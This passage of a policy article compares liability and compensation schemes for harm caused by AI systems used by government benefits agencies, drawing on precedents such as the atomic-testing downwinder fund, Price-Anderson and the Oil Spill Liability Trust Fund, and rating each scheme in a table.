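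A 1984 law mentioned by the Congressional Research Service is a cautionary example. It protected contractors involved in atomic weapons testing by requiring people harmed by the tests to sue the government instead. By 1987, federal appeals courts had ruled that the discretionary function exception protected the government. As a result, people who had developed cancer after living downwind of the Nevada test site could not get damages from either the contractors or the government.

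In 1990 Congress created a fund for people exposed to fallout from aboveground nuclear tests in Nevada. Those who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed certain cancers could get $50,000 without proving that radiation had caused the disease. Congress let the program lapse in 2024, then revived it in 2025 and raised the payment to $100,000. The last of these tests took place in 1962, so even the earliest payments came almost 30 years later.

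### Paying victims first

A no-fault fund could pay much sooner if Congress set it up in advance. Steptoe's list of selected federal bills includes none for an AI fund. But Haykel proposes trying such funds in narrow areas, including automated administrative systems, a category that fits the benefits agency.

Haykel identifies three main difficulties with a fund. Nobody has enough data on AI failures to work out how much money it should collect. If the fund is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out because they don't want to pay for the others. And companies may take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes.

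The first problem is smaller for benefits decisions than for most uses of AI, because an agency can count how many it reverses. Congress could solve the second by making participation compulsory. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could be a model for solving the third. It pays people harmed by a spill if the company responsible doesn't, then tries to recover the money from that company.

An AI fund could work the same way and also charge agencies. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 600 people and the fund pays each of them $5,000 within two months. The fund bills the $3 million to the agency's own budget, minus whatever it can recover from a careless provider or integrator. The agency would have a reason to test the system, and none of the 600 would have to find out whose software caused the error. The main objection is that fixed payments undercompensate the people harmed most. Someone who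 lost a home would need far more than $5,000, so the fund would have to let people with serious losses sue, as some states' no-fault car insurance does.

### How the schemes compare

The table rates each scheme on how carefully suppliers and agencies would act under it, whether victims would be compensated, and whether companies would still sell to the government. The ratings are rough judgments. For the older schemes, "provider care" means care by the supplier of the dangerous product.

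| Scheme | Provider care | Agency care | Compensation | Willingness to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 85-804 | Weak; the government covers what insurance doesn't | Some, if the agency's own budget pays | Good, but only if the victim wins in court | High |
| SAFETY Act | Some before approval, little afterward | None added | Capped, and only for terrorism | High |
| Price-Anderson | Fairly strong, through mutual inspection and fines | Some, where the Energy Department pays for its contractors | Good up to about $16 billion | High |
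| Vaccine program | Weak on design; depends on regulators | None added | Good for listed injuries | High |
| EU AI Act | Strong on paper, from December 2027 | Strong on paper, but fines vary by country | None directly | Somewhat lower, because of compliance costs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strong for physical harm | None; left to national law | Good for injuries, none for purely financial loss | Somewhat lower, because there is no cap |
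| AI LEAD Act | Strong | Very weak | Good if a company is at fault or its product is defective | Lower |
| RISE Act | Rewards disclosure more than safer design | Weak; relies on the professional | Worse than now | Higher |
| Overruling *Hencely* | Weak | None added | Very poor | High |
| No-fault fund that recovers its costs | Depends on how much it recovers | Strong, if it charges the agency's budget | Fast, but too low for the worst cases | Fairly high, if payments are predictable |

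Congress could also combine schemes. Haykel suggests offering immunity only to companies that both pass an independent audit and pay into a compensation fund. Under such a law, the integrator in the benefits example would have to let an auditor test its software on real wage records before it got immunity, and the recipient could collect from the fund without suing anyone. But the agency would keep its quota unless the fund could also charge the agency.
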